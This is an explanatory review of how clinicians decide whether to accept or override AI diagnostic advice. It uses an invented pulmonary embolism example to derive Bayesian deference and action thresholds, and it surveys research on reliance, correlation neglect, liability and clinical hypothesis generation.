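# When Clinicians Accept or Override AI Diagnostic Advice: Models of Hypothesis Testing and Deference Thresholds

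## The decision a clinician faces when an AI suggests a diagnosis

An AI diagnostic system takes data about a patient, such as a scan, blood results or a written history, and returns a diagnosis or a probability for one. The output is usually advice, and the clinician makes the final decision. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) says this changes the clinician's role from producing a diagnosis to reviewing one, then accepting, rejecting or revising it. The agency also warns that people do not always review such output well or consistently.

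When an AI's diagnosis differs from the clinician's, the clinician must judge whether the AI has caught an error or made one, often with little insight into how it reached its diagnosis. Two bodies of research address this judgement. One uses probability and decision theory to work out what a clinician should do, given how reliable the clinician and the AI are. In the other, researchers give clinicians AI advice, some of it wrong, and record what they do.

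Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, 88 of which concerned the interpretation of diagnostic data. In 67 of those 88, researchers compared clinicians working alone with clinicians working with AI, and most diagnostic studies reported a benefit. Such comparisons average over many patients, so they don't show how a clinician chose, or should have chosen, in any one disagreement with the AI.

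### An illustrative case

Suppose a clinician examines a breathless patient and puts the probability of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lung, at 0.80. An AI system then analyzes the patient's data and outputs "no embolism". The case and its numbers are invented for illustration.

This example makes some simplifying assumptions. It includes only two possibilities, embolism and no embolism, while a real differential diagnosis, the set of competing diagnoses a clinician is considering, may include many. It assumes the AI is right for 85% of patients with an embolism and 85% of those without. It also assumes that, given the patient's true condition, the AI's errors are unrelated to the clinician's reasons for settling on 0.80. This last assumption often fails in practice because the clinician and the AI may both use the same scan.

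The 0.80 is a prior probability, here the probability the clinician gives their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice. It is also a measure of their confidence. The AI's reliability has two parts, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. Both are 85 in 100 here.

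A likelihood ratio combines the two by dividing the probability of a finding if a diagnosis is true by its probability if the diagnosis is false. The AI returns "no embolism" for 15% of patients who have one and 85% of patients who do not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.15 divided by 0.85, or about 0.18. A ratio of 1 would leave the probability of embolism unchanged, while a ratio this far below 1 is strong evidence against it.

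The posterior probability is the probability after the new information, and the easiest way to calculate it is to count patients. Of 100 patients like this one, 80 have an embolism, and the AI wrongly clears 12 of them. The other 20 have none, and the AI correctly clears 17. Of the 29 patients with the output "no embolism", 12 therefore have one, or 41%. Multiplying the prior odds of 4 to 1 by the likelihood ratio gives the same answer, as odds of about 0.71 to 1. The AI's advice has lowered the probability of an embolism from 80% to 41%, taking the clinician from fairly sure of the diagnosis to slightly doubtful of it.

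Some commercial embolism software performs better than the invented system, and some performs worse. DePry, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of FDA-Approved AI Algorithms in Detecting Acute Pulmonary Embolism*, pooled six retrospective studies and found a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 98%, though sensitivity in the individual studies ranged from 79.6% to 96.8%. Tudi, Abudoubari and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, tested another product at three hospitals in Xinjiang and found sensitivity and specificity of 80% to 82%. These results need some caution because the article reports 43 AI errors in 600 scans, while its sensitivity and specificity imply about 115. Even so, a clinician cannot assume that a published accuracy figure holds at their own hospital.

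The clinician's 0.80 needs the same scrutiny. A clinician is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so about 80 in 100 judgements made with 80% confidence prove correct. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, gave 553 US primary care practitioners written cases and compared their estimates with the published evidence. For a patient with fever, cough and breathlessness, the median estimate of the probability of pneumonia was 80%, while the evidence supported 25% to 42%.

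Morgan and colleagues also calculated the likelihood ratios implied by the practitioners' answers. After a clear chest X-ray, the practitioners lowered their estimates by about the right factor, but they had started too high and still ended at 50%, compared with 10% to 19% in the evidence. For other tests, they adjusted their estimates by the wrong factor. Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024), in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, found overestimates in all six scenarios they gave to 414 family physicians in Istanbul. Both surveys used written cases, so their findings may not fully apply to patients whom a clinician can examine.

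Poor calibration would change the embolism case substantially. If only 40 of 100 such patients had an embolism, the AI's output would leave a probability of about 11%, and the clinician who started from 80% would still estimate 41%.

### Three actions and four outcomes

The clinician now has three options. They can accept the advice and look for another cause of the breathlessness. They can override it by keeping their own diagnosis and treating the patient for a clot. Or they can gather more evidence, for instance by asking a radiologist to read the scan or ordering an ultrasound of the leg veins, where many such clots form. Gathering evidence takes time, during which an untreated embolism can kill, and the clinician must still eventually settle on a diagnosis.

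With two possible diagnoses and a disagreement, exactly one party is right. Accepting or overriding therefore leads to one of four outcomes.

| | AI advice is right (no embolism) | AI advice is wrong (embolism) |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician accepts** | Correct acceptance: the patient avoids needless treatment | Overreliance: the embolism goes untreated |
| **Clinician overrides** | Underreliance: the patient takes blood thinners for nothing | Correct override: the patient gets the treatment they need |

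Names for these outcomes vary. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, call them correct adherence, detrimental adherence, detrimental overriding and corrective overriding. They note that the accuracy of the human-AI team cannot distinguish these outcomes, because it can rise when people adopt right advice more often or when they get better at telling right advice from wrong. The distinction mattered in their experiment, in which 240 lay participants judged used-car prices with AI help. Some participants were shown that the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications agreed. They followed the advice more, although agreement had no bearing on whether the advice was right.

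Overreliance is accepting advice that should have been rejected, and underreliance is rejecting advice that should have been accepted. The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* leaned towards underreliance. When their first diagnosis was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched only about 10% of the time.

Scoring by outcome judges clinicians on something they cannot know when they choose. On the illustrative numbers, a clinician who accepts "no embolism" has a 41% chance of being scored as overreliant, even if their reasoning was sound. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that outcome scoring can also mislead about why a human-AI team does badly. In several experiments the team did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people followed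 the AI too little, yet case-by-case scoring attributed most of the loss to people accepting wrong advice. Guo and colleagues would instead look at cases where the person and the AI disagree, and compare how often the person follows the AI with how often a perfectly rational decision-maker would. That standard is fairer to the person choosing, but experimenters must first work out what the rational choice was, and outcome scoring remains the usual practice.

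Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice while neglecting evidence against it. One wrong acceptance does not establish it, since careful reasoning can produce the same error. The evidence for it is a pattern, such as clinicians ignoring contrary findings in front of them or abandoning correct diagnoses whenever the AI's output differs. AHRQ notes that time pressure and heavy workloads make automation bias more likely, which is a concern because hospitals often buy these tools to save time.

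### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, and reliance is behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain why the two can differ in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. A person may trust a system highly because its answers tend to match their own, without ever checking whether it is right. Another may distrust the system but follow it anyway because they have no alternative.

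The same gap appears in medicine. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study in which most participants were nurses, participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. Of the 140 studies in Strong and colleagues' review, 57 measured trust; 41 of those used self-reports and only 17 observed what people did. A questionnaire on trust is therefore weak evidence about whether the clinician in the embolism case would accept or override the AI's advice.

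### How the advice reaches the clinician

The timing of the AI advice affects what an observer can learn. In a sequential design, the clinician records a first judgement, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. Tudi and colleagues used this design, with radiologists reading each scan without the AI's results and afterwards reviewing it with them. In a concurrent design, the advice appears together with the case. The clinician may still form an independent view, but nobody records it, and the advice may have shaped it from the start.

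Raees and Papangelis found a sequential design in 20 of their 22 experiments and a concurrent one in 4, with some papers using both. Researchers favour the sequential design because it shows whether a person changed their mind, but clinical software does not always let clinicians form an opinion first. A system that moves suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's list has already given its advice before the radiologist opens the file. Results from sequential experiments may not apply to such systems, and 20 of the 22 experiments tested lay people or crowd workers rather than clinicians.

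The form of the advice also affects the decision. An image classifier is a program trained to sort scans into categories. It returns a label or a probability, sometimes with a mark on the image. The product that Tudi and colleagues tested gives a yes or no for embolism, the location of any clot and a score for the amount of clot. Researchers can measure such a program's sensitivity and specificity by running it on thousands of scans with known answers, so its output has a likelihood ratio that a clinician could in principle use.

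A large language model, the kind of system behind AI chatbots, can take a written case history and return several ranked diagnoses with reasons for each. A single sensitivity figure cannot describe this output. The clinician and the model may also disagree only in part. For example, the clinician's diagnosis may be second on the list, or the clinician may accept one suggestion and reject the rest. Both may also be wrong, which the four outcomes above do not allow for.

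The reasons an AI gives for its diagnosis complicate the decision further. They may remind the clinician of an overlooked finding, which gives the clinician evidence beyond the AI's conclusion, or they may persuade only because they are fluent. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, which concerns students and not clinicians, raises the possibility that a fluent explanation can make an answer more credible even when the reasoning behind it is weak.

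### The deference threshold

A clinician who is barely inclined towards embolism has less reason to resist the AI than one who is nearly certain. The deference threshold is the level of confidence in their own diagnosis below which a clinician who disagrees with the AI adopts its diagnosis. In the illustrative case, the clinician's confidence is 0.80, so a clinician with a threshold of 0.70 overrides the AI, while one with a threshold of 0.90 accepts its diagnosis. The right threshold depends on how reliable the AI is and how much harm each kind of error does.

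The threshold cannot be inferred from an average acceptance rate, because that average includes cases in which the clinician and the AI agreed from the start. A clinician who never changed their mind could appear to accept most advice. Guo and colleagues therefore define reliance only over disagreements. In a sequential experiment, that corresponds to the switch rate, the share of disagreements in which the clinician changes to the AI's diagnosis.

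The switch rate still conceals the rule behind it. Take three invented clinicians who each disagree with the AI ten times.

| Clinician | Rule | Own confidence in the ten disagreements | Switch rate | Choice at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accepts below 0.70 | Four below 0.70, six above | 40% | Overrides |
| B | Accepts below 0.90 | Four below 0.90, six above | 40% | Accepts |
| C | Ignores own confidence | Any | 40% | Accepts four times in ten |

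Clinicians A and B have the same switch rate because B is usually more confident, perhaps from seeing easier patients. Clinician C has no threshold.

The average acceptance rate also doesn't measure whether the clinician accepted the right advice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which an AI is right in two thirds of cases and a person follows it in two thirds of cases. The person's accuracy is 100% if they override the AI only when it is wrong, but 33.3% if they override it only when it is right.

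To estimate a clinician's threshold, researchers need to record the clinician's confidence before the advice and their choice after it, over many cases where the clinician and the AI disagree. The confidence levels also have to fall on both sides of the threshold. If a clinician's confidence is 0.80 or higher in every recorded case and they always override the AI, researchers can conclude only that the threshold is no higher than 0.80.

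## Calculating when AI advice should be accepted

To judge whether a clinician defers to an AI too often or too rarely, researchers need to know where the deference threshold should be. They can calculate it with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The calculation requires the AI's accuracy and a measure of how harmful each kind of error is.

### When both errors cost the same

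Call the clinician's own confidence p and the AI's accuracy a, and suppose the AI is equally accurate for patients with and without the disease. The clinician's prior odds are p/(1 − p). The AI returns the opposite diagnosis with probability 1 − a if the clinician is right, and with probability a if the clinician is wrong. The likelihood ratio of the advice is therefore (1 − a)/a, and multiplying gives the odds that the clinician is right:

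odds after the advice = p/(1 − p) × (1 − a)/a

If the two errors are equally bad, the clinician should choose the more probable diagnosis, which means switching when these odds are below 1. That happens when p/(1 − p) < a/(1 − a), which simplifies to p < a, so the right deference threshold is a, the AI's accuracy.

In the illustrative case, the threshold is 0.85. The clinician's initial probability of embolism is 0.80, which is below the threshold, so they should accept the AI's advice. This lowers the odds of embolism to 0.71, or a probability of 0.41. If they had started at 0.90, the probability would have fallen only to 0.61, and they should have overridden the advice. Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, reach the same rule in an economic model of a physician choosing between two treatments. The physician keeps a choice that conflicts with the AI's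 recommendation only if their prior confidence in that choice exceeds the AI's accuracy.

The margin in the illustrative case is small. If the software had the 80% to 82% sensitivity and specificity of the product tested in Xinjiang, the threshold would almost equal the clinician's own confidence, and accepting the advice would be about as good as overriding it.

Most systems are not equally accurate on both diagnoses, so they have two thresholds for how sure a clinician must be to override them. When the output is "no disease", the threshold is specificity divided by the sum of specificity and the miss rate (1 minus sensitivity). When the output is "disease", it is sensitivity divided by the sum of sensitivity and the false alarm rate (1 minus specificity). For example, embolism software approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a pooled sensitivity of 93% and a pooled specificity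 of 98%. A clinician who suspects an embolism should override "no embolism" only when more than 93% sure, and one who doubts it should override "embolism" only when more than 98% sure.

### When one error costs more

A missed embolism can kill, while needless blood thinners usually do less harm. In *Therapeutic Decision Making* (1975), the physicians Pauker and Kassirer showed how to build such differences into a decision to treat. Their method compares two quantities. The benefit B is how much better off a patient with the disease is if treated. The harm H is how much worse off a patient without the disease is if treated. When the probability of disease is p, treatment gains p × B on average and loses (1 − p) × H. The two balance at the action threshold:

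action threshold = H/(B + H) = 1/(1 + B/H)

The clinician should treat above this probability and not below it. If B equals H, the threshold is 0.50, as in the equal-cost rule. If a missed embolism is four times as bad as a false alarm (a ratio invented for illustration), the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20.

After the AI's advice, the probability of embolism is 0.41, well above the threshold of 0.20, so the clinician should now keep the diagnosis and treat. Counting patients gives the same result. If a missed embolism counts as 4 units of harm and a needless treatment as 1, accepting the advice for all 29 patients with the output "no embolism" leaves 12 embolisms untreated, for 48 units of harm. Overriding it for all 29 leads to 17 needless treatments, for 17 units. Overriding is better whenever a missed embolism is more than 17/12, or about 1.4, times as harmful as a needless treatment.

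The deference threshold moves too. A clinician who thinks there is an embolism should switch when the odds of embolism after the AI's contrary advice fall below H/B, so the prior odds at the threshold are H/B × a/(1 − a). With the illustrative numbers, these odds are 0.25 × 5.67, or about 1.42, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.59. The same H/B ratio raises the threshold for a clinician who thinks there is no embolism when the AI returns "embolism", and that clinician should defer unless they are more than about 96% sure. A clinician should therefore be expected to have a different threshold for each diagnosis when one error does more harm than the other.

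When one error would do more harm than the other, a clinician may also treat for the less likely diagnosis. At 0.41, the clinician thinks the AI is probably right but still treats for an embolism. An experimenter would therefore expect this clinician to switch when asked for the most likely diagnosis, but not when asked about treatment.

The invented ratio of four is cautious compared with published estimates. In *Dual processing model of medical decision-making*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2012) put the risk of death from an untreated embolism at 25% and estimated that the blood thinner heparin reduces it to between 2.5% and 7.5%. They put the risk of life-threatening bleeding from treatment at between 0.037% and 5%. These estimates give action thresholds from 1.6% to 22.2%. With the illustrative AI, the corresponding deference thresholds range from about 0.09 to 0.62. At the lower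 end, a clinician who thinks an embolism is more likely than not should never withhold treatment because this AI disagrees.

Yet Djulbegovic and colleagues also report that most experts recommended blood thinners only when the probability of embolism exceeded 95%. By that standard, the clinician in the illustrative case would not treat even before seeing the AI's output. They attribute the high threshold to physicians combining a calculation of expected outcomes with an intuitive judgement, in which they can regret causing a bleed more than missing a clot. In their worked example, a physician who gives intuition a weight of 0.77, and feels that the harms exceed the benefits by 10 percentage points, has a threshold of 96.6%. Raising the weight to 0.78 takes the threshold past 100%, so that no diagnosis is certain enough to treat. A model this sensitive can fit almost any behaviour after the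 fact, so the example is weak evidence that regret is the cause of the high threshold. But the gap between 22% and 95% is still real, and it changes the right response to the AI far more than a few points of AI accuracy would.

The formula also assumes that the probability of disease and the value of each outcome are independent, as Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) point out in *The threshold model revisited*. This assumption fails when the disease is the event that treatment is meant to prevent. For example, when a patient has already had a clot, doctors may count a second clot twice, as both the "disease" and the bad outcome. In such cases, Djulbegovic and colleagues would treat the underlying condition as certain and ask how high the risk of a second clot must be to justify treatment. The illustrative case avoids this double counting if the harm of a missed embolism is measured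 in deaths.

The same formula accounts for patients' values. If the harm of treatment falls on everyone who receives it, a patient who minds bleeding twice as much as the standard calculation assumes has double the action threshold. In the illustrative case, the threshold would rise from 0.20 to 0.40, just below the probability of 0.41 that remains after the AI's advice.

### When the clinician and the AI share evidence

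These calculations assume that the AI's output is new evidence. Suppose the AI returned "no embolism" partly because of a reassuring blood test that the clinician had already used to arrive at 0.80. Applying the full likelihood ratio would then count the test twice.

One simple way to allow for this is to discount the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. If half of the logarithm is redundant, the ratio of 0.18 becomes its square root, 0.42. The odds of embolism then fall from 4 to 1.68 and the probability to about 0.63, so the clinician should override the advice even if the two possible errors are equally harmful. The deference threshold drops from 0.85 to 0.70. A clinician who starts at 0.80 should keep their diagnosis if at least about a fifth of the logarithm is redundant.

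Shared evidence can also strengthen contrary advice. For example, a clinician diagnoses embolism in 100 patients and is correct in 80 cases, while an AI is right in 85 of the 100. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 3 cases, and the probability of embolism after a disagreement is 41%. If they tend to make the same mistakes because they read the same scan, both might be wrong in 9 cases. The AI is then wrong alone in 6 and the clinician in 11, so the probability falls to 6 in 17, or 35%. When two readers usually err together, a disagreement favours the more accurate one more strongly. How much weight the AI's advice deserves depends on whether the clinician has already considered the reasons behind it, which is hard to judge because AI systems often give no reasons.

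Treating partly shared evidence as independent is called correlation neglect, and its harm is most obvious when the two sources agree. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. The clinician and the AI each detect 70% of cases and each raise a false alarm in 1% of healthy people. One positive finding raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and a second, independent one raises it to 83.1%. If the AI only repeats the clinician's reading of the same X-ray, the probability stays at 6.5%, but a clinician who takes the agreement as independent confirmation will believe it is 83.1%.

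Amin and colleagues then ask when showing a clinician AI advice makes matters worse on average. They imagine a large pool of clues, each an equally noisy reading of some unknown quantity. The clinician and the AI each see some of the clues and average them. The precision of an average is the inverse of its variance and rises with the number of clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the clinician also sees. The clinician knows how precise each average is but treats the two as independent.

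Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, τH the precision of the clinician's information and τA that of the AI's. The expected squared error of a clinician working alone is 1/(τ₀ + τH). With AI advice and correlation neglect it becomes

1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ₀ + τH + τA

The first term is the error the clinician would make if the sources were independent, and the second is the error added by overlap. Withholding the advice produces less error than giving it when λ is above one half and the AI's precision is below (τ₀ + τH)(2λ − 1). Even a weak AI therefore helps if less than half of its information is redundant, but if more than half is, a weak AI adds too little to make up for the double counting.

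A very precise AI creates the opposite problem. The clinician dilutes its good advice with evidence the advice already contains, so the AI does better alone. The table gives the calculation for three illustrative levels of overlap from Amin and colleagues, with τ₀ and τH both set to 1.

| Overlap | Clinician alone is best | Clinician with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | AI precision below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
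| 67% | AI precision below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 85% | AI precision below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

In this setting, the clinician with AI advice is never the best option when the overlap is above 75%. But weak advice can do little harm, since showing it at 67% overlap raises the clinician's expected error by about 2% at most.

Advice does harm only through correlation neglect. A clinician who knew the overlap and allowed for it would never do worse with the advice than without it, and never worse than the AI alone. Amin and colleagues therefore suggest training AI systems to predict what clinicians miss, and designing displays that separate new information from old. They also argue that better AI alone will not reduce the overlap, because a system that finds more clues in the same records finds new and redundant ones in roughly fixed proportions. A new kind of data could change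 those proportions.

For the embolism case, the framework is more useful for indicating direction than for supplying numbers. It models estimates of a continuous quantity rather than a choice between two diagnoses, and it assumes that clinicians completely neglect the overlap and never learn. Experiments with radiologists have found departures from Bayes' rule, but Amin and colleagues leave measuring the overlap in medical diagnosis to future work.

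### Accuracy on this kind of patient

The deference rule must use the AI's accuracy for patients like the one being diagnosed, because an average can hide large differences. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the AI is right for 92% of patients with clear scans, who make up four fifths of the total, and for 57% of those with blurred scans. Its average accuracy is still 85%. An AI reading of "no embolism" lowers the clinician's 80% estimate of embolism to about 26% for a patient with a clear scan, but only to about 75% for one with a blurred scan. A clinician who used the average would accept the advice for both patients and would be wrong to accept it for the second.

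Luan and colleagues build such differences into their model by giving the AI a separate accuracy for each of two patient groups. They assume that accuracy costs more to achieve for the disadvantaged group, because less data is available, and that the physician knows both accuracies. In practice, physicians may have difficulty getting this information. Luan and colleagues note that the FDA had authorised 1,614 AI-enabled medical devices by June 2026, many with little or no published clinical evaluation.

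When an AI gives a probability for each patient, clinicians can use it instead of an average across all patients given the same label. The label "no embolism" might cover one patient with a 2% probability of embolism and another with 10%, though the first result is stronger evidence against embolism. The clinician converts the AI's probability into a likelihood ratio by dividing its odds by the odds of the disease in the population on which the AI bases its probabilities. Without this step, they would count the disease's base rate twice, once in their own estimate and once in the AI's.

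If 20% of that population had an embolism, the base-rate odds are 0.25. When the AI states a probability of 10%, its odds are 0.11, and dividing by the base-rate odds gives a likelihood ratio of 0.44. This leaves the clinician in the example at 64%. A stated probability of 2% leaves them at 25%. If the two possible errors are equally harmful, the clinician should override the advice in the first case and accept it in the second. If the base rate is instead 50%, the clinician should switch to the AI's diagnosis when its stated confidence is higher than their confidence in their own.

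This works only if the AI is well calibrated for the relevant kind of patient, and calibration can vary between groups just as accuracy can. Shared evidence remains a problem even when the clinician and the AI are both well calibrated. Amin and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg showing that, outside restrictive conditions, two calibrated forecasts can't be combined into a forecast that beats both unless there is information on how the two vary together.

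### When it is worth consulting the AI, and what liability changes

Advice is useful for a decision only if it could change that decision. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) applies this principle to diagnostic tests. It derives two thresholds and recommends testing only when the probability of disease lies between them. The same reasoning applies to consulting an AI. If a missed embolism and unnecessary treatment are equally harmful, the illustrative AI can change the choice of a clinician who puts the probability of embolism anywhere between 0.15 and 0.85. If a missed embolism is four times as harmful, the range runs from about 0.04 to 0.59. The clinician at 0.80 is above this second range, so they should treat whatever the AI returns and gain nothing for this decision by consulting it.

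Luan and colleagues add costs and rewards to this picture. In their model, each use of the AI costs the patient something, in money or discomfort, and brings the physician some payment or prestige. The physician consults the AI only if the probability that a given treatment is right lies between

(1 − a) + k and a − k

where k is the net cost of using the AI as a share of the benefit of correct treatment. With an accuracy of 0.85 and an invented k of 0.03, the range is 0.18 to 0.82. Physicians who are nearly certain either way do not consult.

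Liability narrows the range further. A 2024 US federal rule bars health providers that receive federal funds from discriminating through their use of clinical algorithms. Luan and colleagues model the rule as a penalty on physicians who follow wrong advice about a disadvantaged patient from an AI that is less accurate for that group. If the physician gives the penalty a fifth of the weight of the benefit of correct treatment, the range in the invented example shrinks to between 0.21 and 0.79. A physician at 0.80 would then consult the AI for an advantaged patient but not for a disadvantaged one, even if the AI were 85% accurate for disadvantaged patients. A rule meant to protect these patients can therefore reduce their access to a useful tool.

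Physicians in this model never consult the AI and then reject its advice, since they would have paid for information they did not use. Many hospitals, however, run AI on every scan, whether or not a physician requests it. The model's payoffs also cover a physician who has already seen the advice. In that case, the penalty acts like an unequal cost and lowers the deference threshold for a disadvantaged patient from 0.85 to about 0.83 in the same example. The physician at 0.80 would start overriding the AI once the penalty exceeded about 42% of the benefit of correct treatment.

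The effect of liability on AI use can reverse as the penalty grows, because the company that makes the AI earns a fee per use. When physicians stop using the product for disadvantaged patients, the company has a reason to improve accuracy for them, and eventually to offer a product equally accurate for both groups. Simply requiring equal accuracy can leave both groups worse off. Under some conditions, the company meets the requirement mostly by letting accuracy fall for the advantaged group, while physicians use the AI more for disadvantaged patients who gain little from it.

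These results describe a stylised market, and Luan and colleagues do not test them on physicians' behaviour. They leave out malpractice law, which might penalise a physician for ignoring correct advice and so raise the deference threshold again. They also acknowledge that the rule sets no fixed penalty, and that a 2025 executive order told agencies to give low priority to enforcing this kind of liability. The finding that consultation is worthwhile only at intermediate probabilities is more secure, because it follows from the value of information and does not depend on how courts interpret the rule.

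### Are clinicians' probabilities too vague to use?

An obvious objection is that no clinician has a probability of exactly 0.80 in mind. *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, a 1999 commentary by Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi on Pauker and Kassirer's first paper, acknowledges that people have a poor grasp of probabilities and find it hard to put values on outcomes. Words are no more reliable than numbers, since physicians attach very different probabilities to "unlikely" or "possible".

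Pauker and Kassirer presented their method as a way to analyse the effect of "soft" clinical data. Gouvernet and colleagues note that it can be used without exact values, because a sensitivity analysis shows whether the conclusion holds when the inputs change. The clinician only needs to know whether the probability is above or below a threshold.

Suppose the clinician in the illustrative case can only place the probability of embolism between 0.70 and 0.90. After the AI's advice, the range is 0.29 to 0.61. If a missed embolism is four times as bad as a false alarm, the whole range lies above the action threshold of 0.20, so the clinician should treat despite the vague estimate. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.50, which falls within the range, and the calculation cannot determine whether to treat. The objection therefore applies in close cases, but in those cases the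 expected loss from choosing wrongly is usually small.

Some evidence suggests that physicians' choices follow thresholds even if they do no arithmetic. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, written cases of suspected embolism and of leukaemia. The embolism cases held the probability of disease at 50% and varied the benefits and harms of treatment. Fewer participants chose to treat as the action threshold rose. A model that combined calculation with intuition and regret matched their choices better than a model based on expected outcomes alone. The study was small, and its instructions included the calculated threshold for the first case of each disease. It therefore shows that physicians respond to thresholds in the right direction when they are told the benefits and harms, but not that they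 would work out the thresholds unaided.

Bias is a more serious problem than vagueness. A sensitivity analysis protects the clinician only if the true probability lies within the range they consider, and the surveys of practitioners' estimates found large errors, mostly in one direction. If the true figure were the 40 in 100 considered earlier, the clinician's range of 0.70 to 0.90 would not include it. The AI's advice would then lower the probability to 11%, below even the action threshold of 0.20, so a clinician who confidently overrode the advice should have accepted it.

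## How clinicians form and test diagnostic hypotheses

The threshold calculations assume that the clinician already has a diagnosis and a probability for it. To get there, the clinician must decide which diseases to consider, which findings to look for and how to interpret them. AI advice can affect any of these steps, and psychologists disagree about how clinicians carry them out.

### Early hypotheses and illness scripts

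In the classic account, Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka's *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), diagnosis is hypothetico-deductive, meaning that the clinician forms a few hypotheses, considers what each would lead them to expect, and gathers findings that support or exclude them. *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation* (Kostopoulou, Mousoulis and Delaney, 2009) reports that clinicians form these hypotheses in the first few minutes of a consultation, possibly the first seconds. Starting with a guess makes the problem manageable, because a symptom such as breathlessness has far more causes than anyone could test for.

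Medical teachers often present this as the ideal way to reason. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues note in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) that other accounts may better describe experienced clinicians working under time pressure. One is illness script theory. An illness script is a clinician's mental picture of a disease, including who tends to get it, what brings it on and how it develops. A clinician with a good script for embolism may recognise one in a patient who has a swollen calf and becomes breathless a week after knee surgery, without working through a list of alternatives.

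Clinicians can reach a diagnosis by recognition, without deliberating. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) gives the example of an emergency physician who recognises a severe type of heart attack and acts at once. In its model of clinical reasoning, clinicians switch to slower analysis when the case is atypical, the stakes are high or intuition leaves them unsure.

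The two accounts can also describe different stages of one diagnosis. According to *How expert clinicians intuitively recognize a medical diagnosis*, experts generate hypotheses by intuition and then test them by analysis. The intuitive stage seems to matter a lot. In *The Role of Physicians’ First Impressions in the Diagnosis of Possible Cancers*, Kostopoulou, Sirota and colleagues (2017) found a strong association between family physicians' first impressions and their later diagnoses and decisions. Some association is expected, since testing should often confirm a good first impression.

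### How memory supplies the hypotheses

Neither account explains in detail why a clinician thinks of some diseases and not others. *Diagnostic hypothesis generation and human judgment* (Thomas, Dougherty and colleagues, 2008) proposed a computational model of this process called HyGene, short for "hypothesis generation". Its six steps can be illustrated with a breathless patient.

1. The findings so far act as a cue to memory and activate traces of past patients, most strongly those who resemble this one.
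2. The strongly activated traces blend into a composite picture of what such patients had.
3. The clinician's memory compares this composite with their general knowledge of diseases, and the diseases that match become candidates.
4. A candidate enters working memory, the small store of things a person can keep in mind at once, if it is more active than the weakest hypothesis already there. Retrieval stops after a run of failures.
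5. The clinician judges how probable each hypothesis is by comparing its support in memory with that of the others in working memory.
6. These hypotheses guide the next question or test. The result joins the findings, and the cycle can start again.

The fifth step predictably leads clinicians to overestimate the probabilities of the diagnoses they consider when they overlook another. Suppose the right probabilities are 0.5 for embolism, 0.3 for pneumonia and 0.2 for heart failure, but the clinician doesn't think of heart failure. The clinician then divides all the probability between the other two, giving embolism about 0.63 and pneumonia 0.38. This may be one reason why practitioners overestimate the probability of the diagnosis they are asked about, as they did in the surveys by Morgan and Ataç.

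In this model, common diseases should come to mind more easily because they have left more traces. *Determinants of Diagnostic Hypothesis Generation* supports that prediction. Physicians read case histories that fitted both a common, milder disease and a rarer, more serious one. How often and in what order they thought of each disease depended on how common it was, as well as on the symptoms and background information. They showed little sign of neglecting base rates.

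The order of the findings may matter too. *Data Acquisition Dynamics and Hypothesis Generation* extends HyGene with a model of how items gain and lose strength in working memory. A finding that has faded by the time the clinician searches their memory would then have less influence on which diseases they consider.

### Short checks in a fixed order

Sengupta and Panda (2026), in *How Clinicians Think and What AI Can Learn From It*, argue that clinicians mostly use simple methods, frequently fast-and-frugal trees. These are short sequences of yes-or-no checks, each of which can end the search. In an invented tree for suspected embolism, the clinician might first check blood pressure and treat at once if it is dangerously low. If it isn't, the clinician checks for a swollen leg and orders a scan if there is one. If there is no swelling, the clinician asks about recent surgery, then orders the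 scan if there was any and looks for another cause if not.

A clinician who follows such a rule never adds up the evidence. If the patient has a swollen leg, the clinician orders a scan without weighing the other findings, even if many of them point to pneumonia.

Sengupta and Panda give two reasons why this can be better than calculating expected outcomes. Clinicians can often rank outcomes, for example judging a fatal clot worse than a treatable bleed, but cannot say how much worse one is than another. Errors also arise between the patient's true condition and what the clinician perceives, infers and records. When these errors are larger than the gap between two options, a small change in the inputs reverses the calculated choice. A rule that only discards clearly worse options, or picks the option with the least bad worst case, is more stable.

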